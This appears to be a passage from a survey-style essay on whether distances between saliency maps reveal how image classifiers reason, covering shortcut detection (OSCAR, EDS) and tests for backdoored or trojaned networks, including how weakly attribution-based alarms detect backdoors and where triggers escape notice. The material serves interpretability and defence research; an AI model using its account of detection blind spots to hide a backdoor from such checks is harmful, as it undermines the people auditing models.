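For the missing classes, this test is fairer than the first because it uses images of the missing class, but the results were still mostly close to chance. A network trained without images of academic gowns must misclassify a photograph of one, but it may still depend on the same region of the photograph as a normal network does. Its maps can then resemble the normal network's.

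Denain and Steinhardt were surprised that the results for the class number were no better when every training image carried the number, and were much worse for Integrated Gradients. This network may have behaved abnormally on ordinary images too, because it was never trained on an image without a number. Its anomaly scores could then have been high for both sets of images, with little difference between them.

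### Comparing networks region by region

Both tests by Denain and Steinhardt require a set of normal networks, and neither identifies the cue that an altered network relies on. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, start from a suspected cue. Their method, OSCAR, uses three networks. In one of their examples, the suspicion is that a network that identifies blond hair relies on gender:

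- The test network identifies blond hair and may have learned the shortcut.
- The baseline network identifies blond hair too, but it learned from data in which hair colour and gender are nearly independent.
- The attribute network identifies gender.

If the test network uses gender as a shortcut, its saliency maps should resemble the attribute network's more closely than expected from the baseline.

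OSCAR computes a saliency map of each test image for each network, usually with Grad-CAM, and divides the map into regions. These can be squares, patches that follow typical edges in the images, or the parts of an anatomical atlas. OSCAR averages the saliency in each region and ranks the regions within the image, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. For each network, it then takes the median rank of each region over all the test images. These medians form the network's rank profile, which shows which regions usually matter most to that network.

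Finally, OSCAR computes the partial correlation between the profiles of the test and attribute networks, controlling for the baseline's profile. The table shows an invented example with four regions, where 1 is the most important.

| Network | Hair | Face | Shoulders | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribute | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| First test network | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
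| Second test network | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The first test network's profile has a correlation of 0.6 with the attribute network's, but most of this similarity comes from things that all three networks share, such as ranking hair and face above the rest. The partial correlation, which controls for these shared features, is −0.11, so nothing suggests a gender shortcut. For the second test network, the ordinary correlation is 0.8 and the partial correlation is still 0.67.

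Achara and colleagues tried this on three collections of images, creating a strong link between the label and gender or sex in each test network's training data:

- CelebA contains photographs of faces. The test network learned from 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who weren't blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond.
- CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and the label is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The women in the training data nearly always had it and the men nearly always didn't, with 25 exceptions in each group.
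- ADNI contains brain scans, and the label is Alzheimer's disease. Most of the men's scans showed the disease and nearly all of the women's did not.

The partial correlations were high on all three. The ranges cover several ways of dividing the maps into regions.

| Images | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI | 0.89 | Not tested |

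Achara and colleagues then gradually added more exceptions to the training data, which weakened the link between the label and the attribute. The partial correlation fell, and accuracy on the worst-performing group (such as blond men) improved. The ordinary correlation between the test and attribute networks changed much less, and on CheXpert it stayed about the same. Controlling for the baseline therefore makes the measure much more informative.

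The maps also compare well with activations. A simple classifier could recover gender almost perfectly from the late activations of the CelebA ResNet-50, whether the network had learned from biased or balanced data. The classifier's area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.982 for the biased network and 0.972 for the balanced one. Yet only the biased network performed poorly on the exceptions and had a high partial correlation.

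On CelebA, the partial correlation became negative once the exceptions made up a large share of the training data. Achara and colleagues interpret this as the test network moving away from regions associated with gender, and suggest that the shortcut is localised. On CheXpert, the correlation mostly approached zero, which they take as a sign of a more diffuse shortcut. But a test network trained on nearly balanced data should differ from the baseline mainly by chance, so we would expect a correlation near zero on CelebA as well.

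The smoothness of the maps could be part of the reason. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions for images of this size, so the regions of a fine grid are far from independent. If smoothness left the equivalent of ten independent values, two unrelated profiles would typically have a correlation of around 0.3, positive or negative. Achara and colleagues test for significance by shuffling the regions, but this also destroys the smoothness and can make a chance correlation look significant. Their confidence intervals come from resampling images, which doesn't show how much the result would change with newly trained networks. They did retrain the networks with different seeds on CelebA, and the partial correlations were stable.

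The rank profiles also depend on the images being aligned, so Achara and colleagues cropped the faces and matched the brain scans to an atlas. Alignment doesn't help distinguish two cues that share a region. On CheXpert, the regions associated with effusion partly overlap those associated with sex, so a region could rank highly for a test network because of either cue.

A high correlation means that a network probably relies on cues related to the attribute, but the OSCAR paper describes this evidence as correlational. It doesn't assume that the baseline is free of shortcuts or treat the remaining similarity as proof of a shortcut. A user must also suspect a particular attribute, have labels for it and have enough balanced data to train the baseline. With those labels, comparing accuracy between groups can already reveal a problem, so OSCAR's main contribution is to suggest where in the image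 the problem comes from.

Achara and colleagues tested this location information with an intervention. They used the rank profiles to calculate which regions linked the test network to the attribute network and which linked it to the baseline. Just before the network's final layer, they reduced the weight of features in the regions linked to the attribute network and raised it in the regions linked to the baseline. As a control, they moved the same weights to other positions. The table shows the accuracy for the worst-performing group.

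| Network | Original | OSCAR's weights | Moved weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

For the CelebA ResNet-50, this is strong evidence that the regions matter to the network's decisions, since the same weights in other positions hardly helped on average. It doesn't separate the benefit of weakening gender cues from that of strengthening hair cues, because the researchers did both at once. They also used labelled images to choose how strongly to adjust the weights. On CheXpert, the effect was small for one network and slightly harmful for the other, although the partial correlations were almost as high as on CelebA.

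## Whether distances between maps are evidence of the model's reasoning

Researchers who compare saliency maps disagree about what the comparisons show. Lapuschkin and colleagues make the strongest claim, that when a classifier's maps for one class fall into groups, the groups reveal strategies it has learned. Achara and colleagues treat the correlations they find between region rankings as evidence that a network may rely on a cue, but not as formal proof. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that explanations from networks that predict people's behaviour are, for now, "weak evidence for cognitive mechanism".

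That last conclusion is about human minds. It rules out a two-step inference, from a map to what a network uses and from there to what people use. Maps from different architectures disagreed, so they are a poor guide to what people use, but each map could still be right about its own network. The conclusions about networks are narrower. Good predictions don't establish what a network uses, since the VGG networks predicted authenticity mostly by tracking image quality. A stable map isn't necessarily correct either, and Re Depaolini and Hasson call consistency necessary but not sufficient.

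A more modest view is that maps are a source of hypotheses. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveys how researchers use saliency maps for game-playing agents and criticises interpretations that no experiment could refute, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with people, found mixed results overall but still describes the maps as valuable for detecting bias. These positions are compatible if researchers use something other than the map to test what it leads them to suspect.

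To get from a distance between maps to a difference in reasoning, we have to assume four things:

1. The maps mark what the outputs depend on.
2. The distance keeps the differences that matter and drops the rest.
3. Nothing else explains the distance, such as the images' content, the objects' positions, the architecture, the maps' resolution or the saliency method.
4. Knowing which pixels an output depends on tells us how the classifier reasons.

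### Do the maps mark what the outputs depend on?

Faithfulness can differ between networks, so a distance may compare a more faithful map with a less faithful one. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran the deletion test on 140 images that four kinds of network all classified correctly. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.22 for a small vision transformer, 0.45 for another transformer, and 0.50 and 0.55 for two convolutional networks. Differences in accuracy can't explain the gap, but differences in how the networks respond to damaged images might. Re Depaolini and Hasson found a similar problem with LIME, whose simple model had an average fit (R²) of about 0.6 for one VGG network but only 0.43 for ResNet152.

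The distance between two imperfect maps can still be informative, because errors that the maps share may cancel out. For example, if the correct maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the method adds 0.5 to every pixel of both, the Euclidean distance between the maps is still 1.41. But the results above suggest that some errors differ between the networks, and those errors don't cancel.

A map can also look wrong but correctly mark a region the network relies on. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a network on pictures in which a white square in one corner indicates "automobile". On test pictures without the square, the brightest point of the network's Grad-CAM map still falls in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain gradient. With either method, the brightest point rarely falls there for a network that never saw the square. It makes sense for the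 first network's maps to mark the empty corner, because a white square there would affect its output. In this case, comparing the two networks' maps would expose the shortcut even on pictures without the square, but it helps that the square is always in the same place.

### Does the distance keep the right differences?

The evidence is less encouraging for someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained normal networks and networks that relied on a planted cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They used SSIM to compare maps from the two kinds of network on images without the cue. None of the methods they tested could conclusively reveal the shortcut. They also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit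 for use. Participants who didn't know about the possible cues couldn't detect the shortcut with any of the explanations, including SmoothGrad maps.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the maps may contain the information even if SSIM doesn't detect it. They train a second classifier to predict from a map whether the network that produced it had the shortcut, rather than measuring a distance between maps. For each cue, they trained 100 normal networks and 100 with the shortcut. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and the other 30 to test it. They also tried artificial maps whose quality they could control. The table gives their results for simple pictures of shapes.

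| Maps | SSIM between normal and shortcut networks, on images without the cue | Accuracy of the second classifier, on all images |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, correct | 0.991 | 82% |
| Artificial, correct with added noise | 0.993 | 70% |
| Artificial, only noise | 0.996 | 51% |
| Real, with a square as the cue | 0.877 | 80% |
| Real, with a stripe | 0.880 | 83% |
| Real, with noise over the whole image | 0.877 | 72% |

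SSIM barely differs between perfect maps and pure noise, while the second classifier does well on perfect maps and no better than guessing on noise. Two unrelated noise maps should have an SSIM near zero. The saliency scores may have been tiny compared with the range the software expected, in which case the constants in the SSIM formula would push every SSIM value towards 1.

So a poor distance doesn't prove that the maps are uninformative. But the second classifier learned from 70 networks that had the shortcut it was meant to detect, and someone who doesn't suspect a shortcut can't collect such examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes classifiers that detect tampered networks from patterns in their attributions, and the same limit applies to them. Their area under the ROC curve reached 0.99 on malware detectors for PDF files. According to the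 report, the approach may not suit tasks such as object detection, where triggers usually don't stand out in the attributions.

Preprocessing can also determine the result. Suppose most photographs in a collection have their subject on the left, so the average of all the maps is (5, 0.5, 0.5). Two of the maps are (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). Their Pearson correlation is 0.93, but if we first subtract the average map from each, it is −1. Both values are correct, but the first includes what all the maps have in common and the second doesn't. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces a surprising claim in neuroscience to this choice. An untrained network had seemed to match activity in the visual cortex better than a trained one, but the result depended on whether the researchers subtracted each unit's average response before calculating the dissimilarity matrices.

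### What else could explain the distance?

Even when the distance measure is well chosen, maps can differ for reasons unrelated to the cues a network uses. *Saliency Maps Contain Network "Fingerprints"* shows that a separate network can learn to identify which of several networks produced a map. This holds for several saliency methods, and for both plain convolutional networks and ResNets. Recognising these fingerprints doesn't show whether they come from the networks' reliance on different cues or from side effects of architecture and training that have no bearing on the decision.

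Image content can instead make maps look alike. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomised the layers of a crop disease classifier, starting from the output. After the final layer and the last block of features were randomised, SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. Some similarity is legitimate because the remaining layers kept their learned weights. But two networks could have SmoothGrad maps with a correlation of 0.8 even if they used what their early layers detect in completely different ways.

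The distance between two maps can also depend on the question each one is meant to answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have never agreed on what the maps are for. A map for "Why husky?" and a map for "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" can be far apart, even though both explain the same decision by the same network.

We can answer these objections by measuring the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for chance. The paper recommends testing explanations against explicit alternatives. Jaheen did this for image content, using a map made without a classifier.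 *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compares maps with the best trivial control instead of a random map. If most horses are near the centre of the photograph, a fixed bright spot in the centre is much harder to beat than random noise. Such controls can make a distance much better evidence, but they only rule out the alternatives that someone thought of.

### Do the pixels reveal the reasoning?

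Even if the maps were faithful, the distance suitable and other explanations ruled out by the controls, we would know only that two outputs depend on different pixels, not what the classifier does with them. Neuroscientists call this problem reverse inference. They used to infer a mental process from the brain region that was active, which is unreliable because one region can take part in many processes.

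People may be unable to tell from a map which of two marked things matters more. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 people looked at saliency maps of pictures with captions printed on them. The network relied much more on the picture than on the caption, but the participants identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

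*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies a stricter standard for explanations, taken from philosophy of science, to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks. It counts an explanation as valid only if it describes a causal chain inside the network step by step and makes predictions that could turn out false. A distance between saliency maps doesn't describe any steps, so it doesn't meet this standard.

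A distance between maps can still be evidence for a claim about the model's reasoning. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a researcher recovers information about location from a model's activations. This shows that the information is present but not what role it has, and the paper maintains that the finding is still evidence. Combined with background theory or causal evidence, it can support a broader claim about what the model does. A distance can contribute in the same way, although what it contributes depends on whether it is small or large.

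### Why close maps don't show the same reasoning

Two classifiers recognise cardinals in photographs divided into quarters. The bird's head is in the upper left quarter. Classifier A has a "cardinal" logit of 4 if that quarter is red and 0 otherwise. Classifier B has a logit of 4 if the quarter contains the outline of a crested head and 0 otherwise. If we cover the quarters one at a time with grey, both logits fall by 4 for the upper left and don't change for the others. Both maps are (4, 0, 0, 0), so the distance is zero under every measure. Changing the colour and the shape separately tells the classifiers apart:

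| What is in the upper left | Logit of A (colour) | Logit of B (shape) |
|---|---|---|
| Red head | 4 | 4 |
| Grey head with the same outline | 0 | 4 |
| Plain red square | 4 | 0 |

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes that heat maps for different bird species usually mark the head or upper body and look almost identical. The maps don't show whether the decision depended on a colour, a texture, the shape of a body part or the relative positions of the parts.

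A finer map might help distinguish a classifier that uses shape from one that uses colour, since the first should depend mostly on pixels along the object's outline and the second on pixels throughout its interior. But a Grad-CAM cell often covers both outline and interior, and pixel-level gradients vary so much between training runs that the variation could hide the difference. Even a perfect pixel map couldn't easily separate colour from texture, because both fill the interior.

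Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised the shapes, but most of the networks classified cats and butterflies as things like crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, a network that relies on fur texture and one that relies on the outline could both produce saliency maps that mark the cat.

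Maps can also be close because one of them is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues found that a normal network's map of an image with the planted cue could resemble the map of a network that relied on the cue. To test which networks relied on it, they added the cue to images of other classes and measured how often the prediction changed to the cue's class. It changed less than 10% of the time for the normal networks and more than 85% of the time for the others.

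If reasoning means internal computation, two networks can compute the same function and still reason differently. Take two small networks that add two pixels. The first passes x₁ and x₂ to separate hidden units and adds them in the next layer, while the second adds them in a single hidden unit. Both have the input gradient (1, 1) for every image, so the distance between their gradient maps is always zero. But the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce different hidden activations in the first network and the same activation in the second. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse two-layer linear networks and find that networks can have similar functions without similar internal representations, and vice versa.

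They also found an exception, which is the best argument for treating similar behaviour as evidence of internal similarity. A network whose output barely changes when its weights change slightly has much less freedom in its internal representations, which must be specific to the task. If training tends to produce such networks, those that behave alike may also be more alike internally than the general result suggests. We would still have to check this for the networks in question.

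Other ways of comparing networks have the same problem. Model stitching, for example, joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and checks whether the combination works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that earlier researchers successfully stitched together networks trained to use different visual cues. The paper agrees with them that the resulting high similarity is misleading, and argues that a meaningful measure should reflect whether two networks rely on similar cues.

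### Why distant maps don't show different reasoning

A large distance between two networks' maps does not imply that their predictions differ. Adding the same function of the image to all of a network's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged for every image, but can produce maps that are far from the original ones.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes the strongest case on the other side. Researchers often change an input slightly, find that the map changes while the predicted class stays the same, and blame the saliency method. The paper argues that the model's reasoning may have changed too. Many different calculations can lead to the same class, since even with 1,000 classes the label carries less than 10 bits of information. On this view, a faithful method should give different maps when the reasoning changes.

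An experiment with agents that choose a sequence of actions supports this. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) used formal verification to confirm that several agents behaved identically in their environment, although saliency methods gave them different attributions. The agents behaved differently when conditions changed, so the different attributions had accompanied a real difference between them. The paper does not establish which differences in attribution go with which changes in behaviour.

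Both sides can be right, because two classifiers can give "the same output" on every possible image or only on the photographs someone has tested. In the first case, no change to a photograph will make their outputs differ, so the distance between their maps doesn't reflect a difference in what their decisions depend on. In the second, the distance may be the first sign of a real difference. For instance, a classifier that uses the horse and one that uses the source tag can agree on every photograph that contains both. To find out which case applies, we can alter the regions where the maps differ and check whether the outputs still match.

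This test needs more care when it involves one classifier and two photographs. If the horse is in a different place in each photograph, altering both regions would confirm that the decisions depend on different places, even though the classifier uses the same cue in both photographs.

### How much one distance should change our minds

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the accuracy of an explanation as the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. Dividing one explanation's accuracy by another's gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a distance supports the first explanation over the second.

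Denain and Steinhardt's test provides figures for an example, where an alarm means that a network scores higher than all 12 normal ones. With Integrated Gradients, the test raised an alarm for one of six networks with a backdoor, and it would do so for a further normal network about once in 13 times. The ratios are therefore

alarm: (1/6) / (1/13) ≈ 2.2

silence: (5/6) / (12/13) ≈ 0.9

Suppose that one network in ten has a backdoor. An alarm then raises the probability that a given network has one from 10% to 19%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 9%, so either result is only weak evidence.

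These figures assume that a normal network differs from the other 12 only in its random seed, and that any backdoor is of the same kinds as the six in the test. If normal networks with other training settings raised an alarm one time in six, the ratio would be 1 and an alarm would not be evidence of a backdoor. With only six backdoors tested, one detection is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 64% (a 95% confidence interval), so the ratio for an alarm could be anywhere from 0.05 to 8.3. The ratio also depends on the distance measure. For guided backpropagation, it ranges from 2.2 to 10.8 for the same maps, depending on the network inside LPIPS.

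Attributions can provide stronger evidence when the question is simpler. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take both an image and a text, and measures how much the image, the text and their interaction contribute to each decision. It flags decisions whose contributions are unusual compared with a reference population. At one threshold, it flagged 81% of the decisions that relied on a planted shortcut in the text and at most 6.7% of those without a shortcut, a ratio of at least about 12. However, the shortcut had a large effect, raising the text's average contribution from 41% to 73%. The method also only has to identify which kind of input was responsible, not which part of a picture.

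A high ratio favours one explanation only over the one it is compared with. In the backdoor example, the alternative was a normal network with a different seed. An ordinary shortcut might raise an alarm just as often as a backdoor, and then the ratio wouldn't help us tell the two apart.

### What other evidence adds

By itself, a distance greater than zero supports only the claim that something about the two decisions differs, and only if the saliency method adds no random noise. A distance of zero doesn't rule out a difference, as the cardinal classifiers show.

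Comparing the distance between two networks' saliency maps with a reference distribution, such as the distances between networks that differ only in their random seeds, can show that chance in training is an unlikely cause of the difference. But this comparison can't show whether the maps differ because the networks use different cues, because their architectures differ, or because one has smoother gradients.

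Agreement between methods is more convincing when the methods have different weaknesses. If Grad-CAM and covering patches of the image both indicate that two networks depend on different regions, Grad-CAM's averaged gradients and the networks' reaction to unfamiliar grey squares are unlikely to have produced the same error. Agreement adds much less when the methods share a flaw, such as copying edges from the photograph.

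Altering the marked regions, as was done with the source tag, can show that two decisions depend on different regions. Showing that the model used a different strategy for each decision requires testing many photographs and changing one property at a time, such as removing a bird's colour but keeping its outline.

Interventions can also show how a network combines regions, which a single map does not show. *Comparing the Decision Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation* (2024) finds small sets of image patches that are enough for a network to give its answer, then deletes patches from a set and measures how much of the class's probability remains. The probability should fall quickly if the network needs several parts of an object together, but most of it should remain if the network can recognise the object from any one of them.

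The hardest claim to support is that two networks use different internal computations to reach their decisions. Even changing the input may not distinguish a network that sorts a list from one that counts duplicates. Researchers would have to intervene on the networks' internal activations and check whether the outputs change as expected for sorting or for counting.
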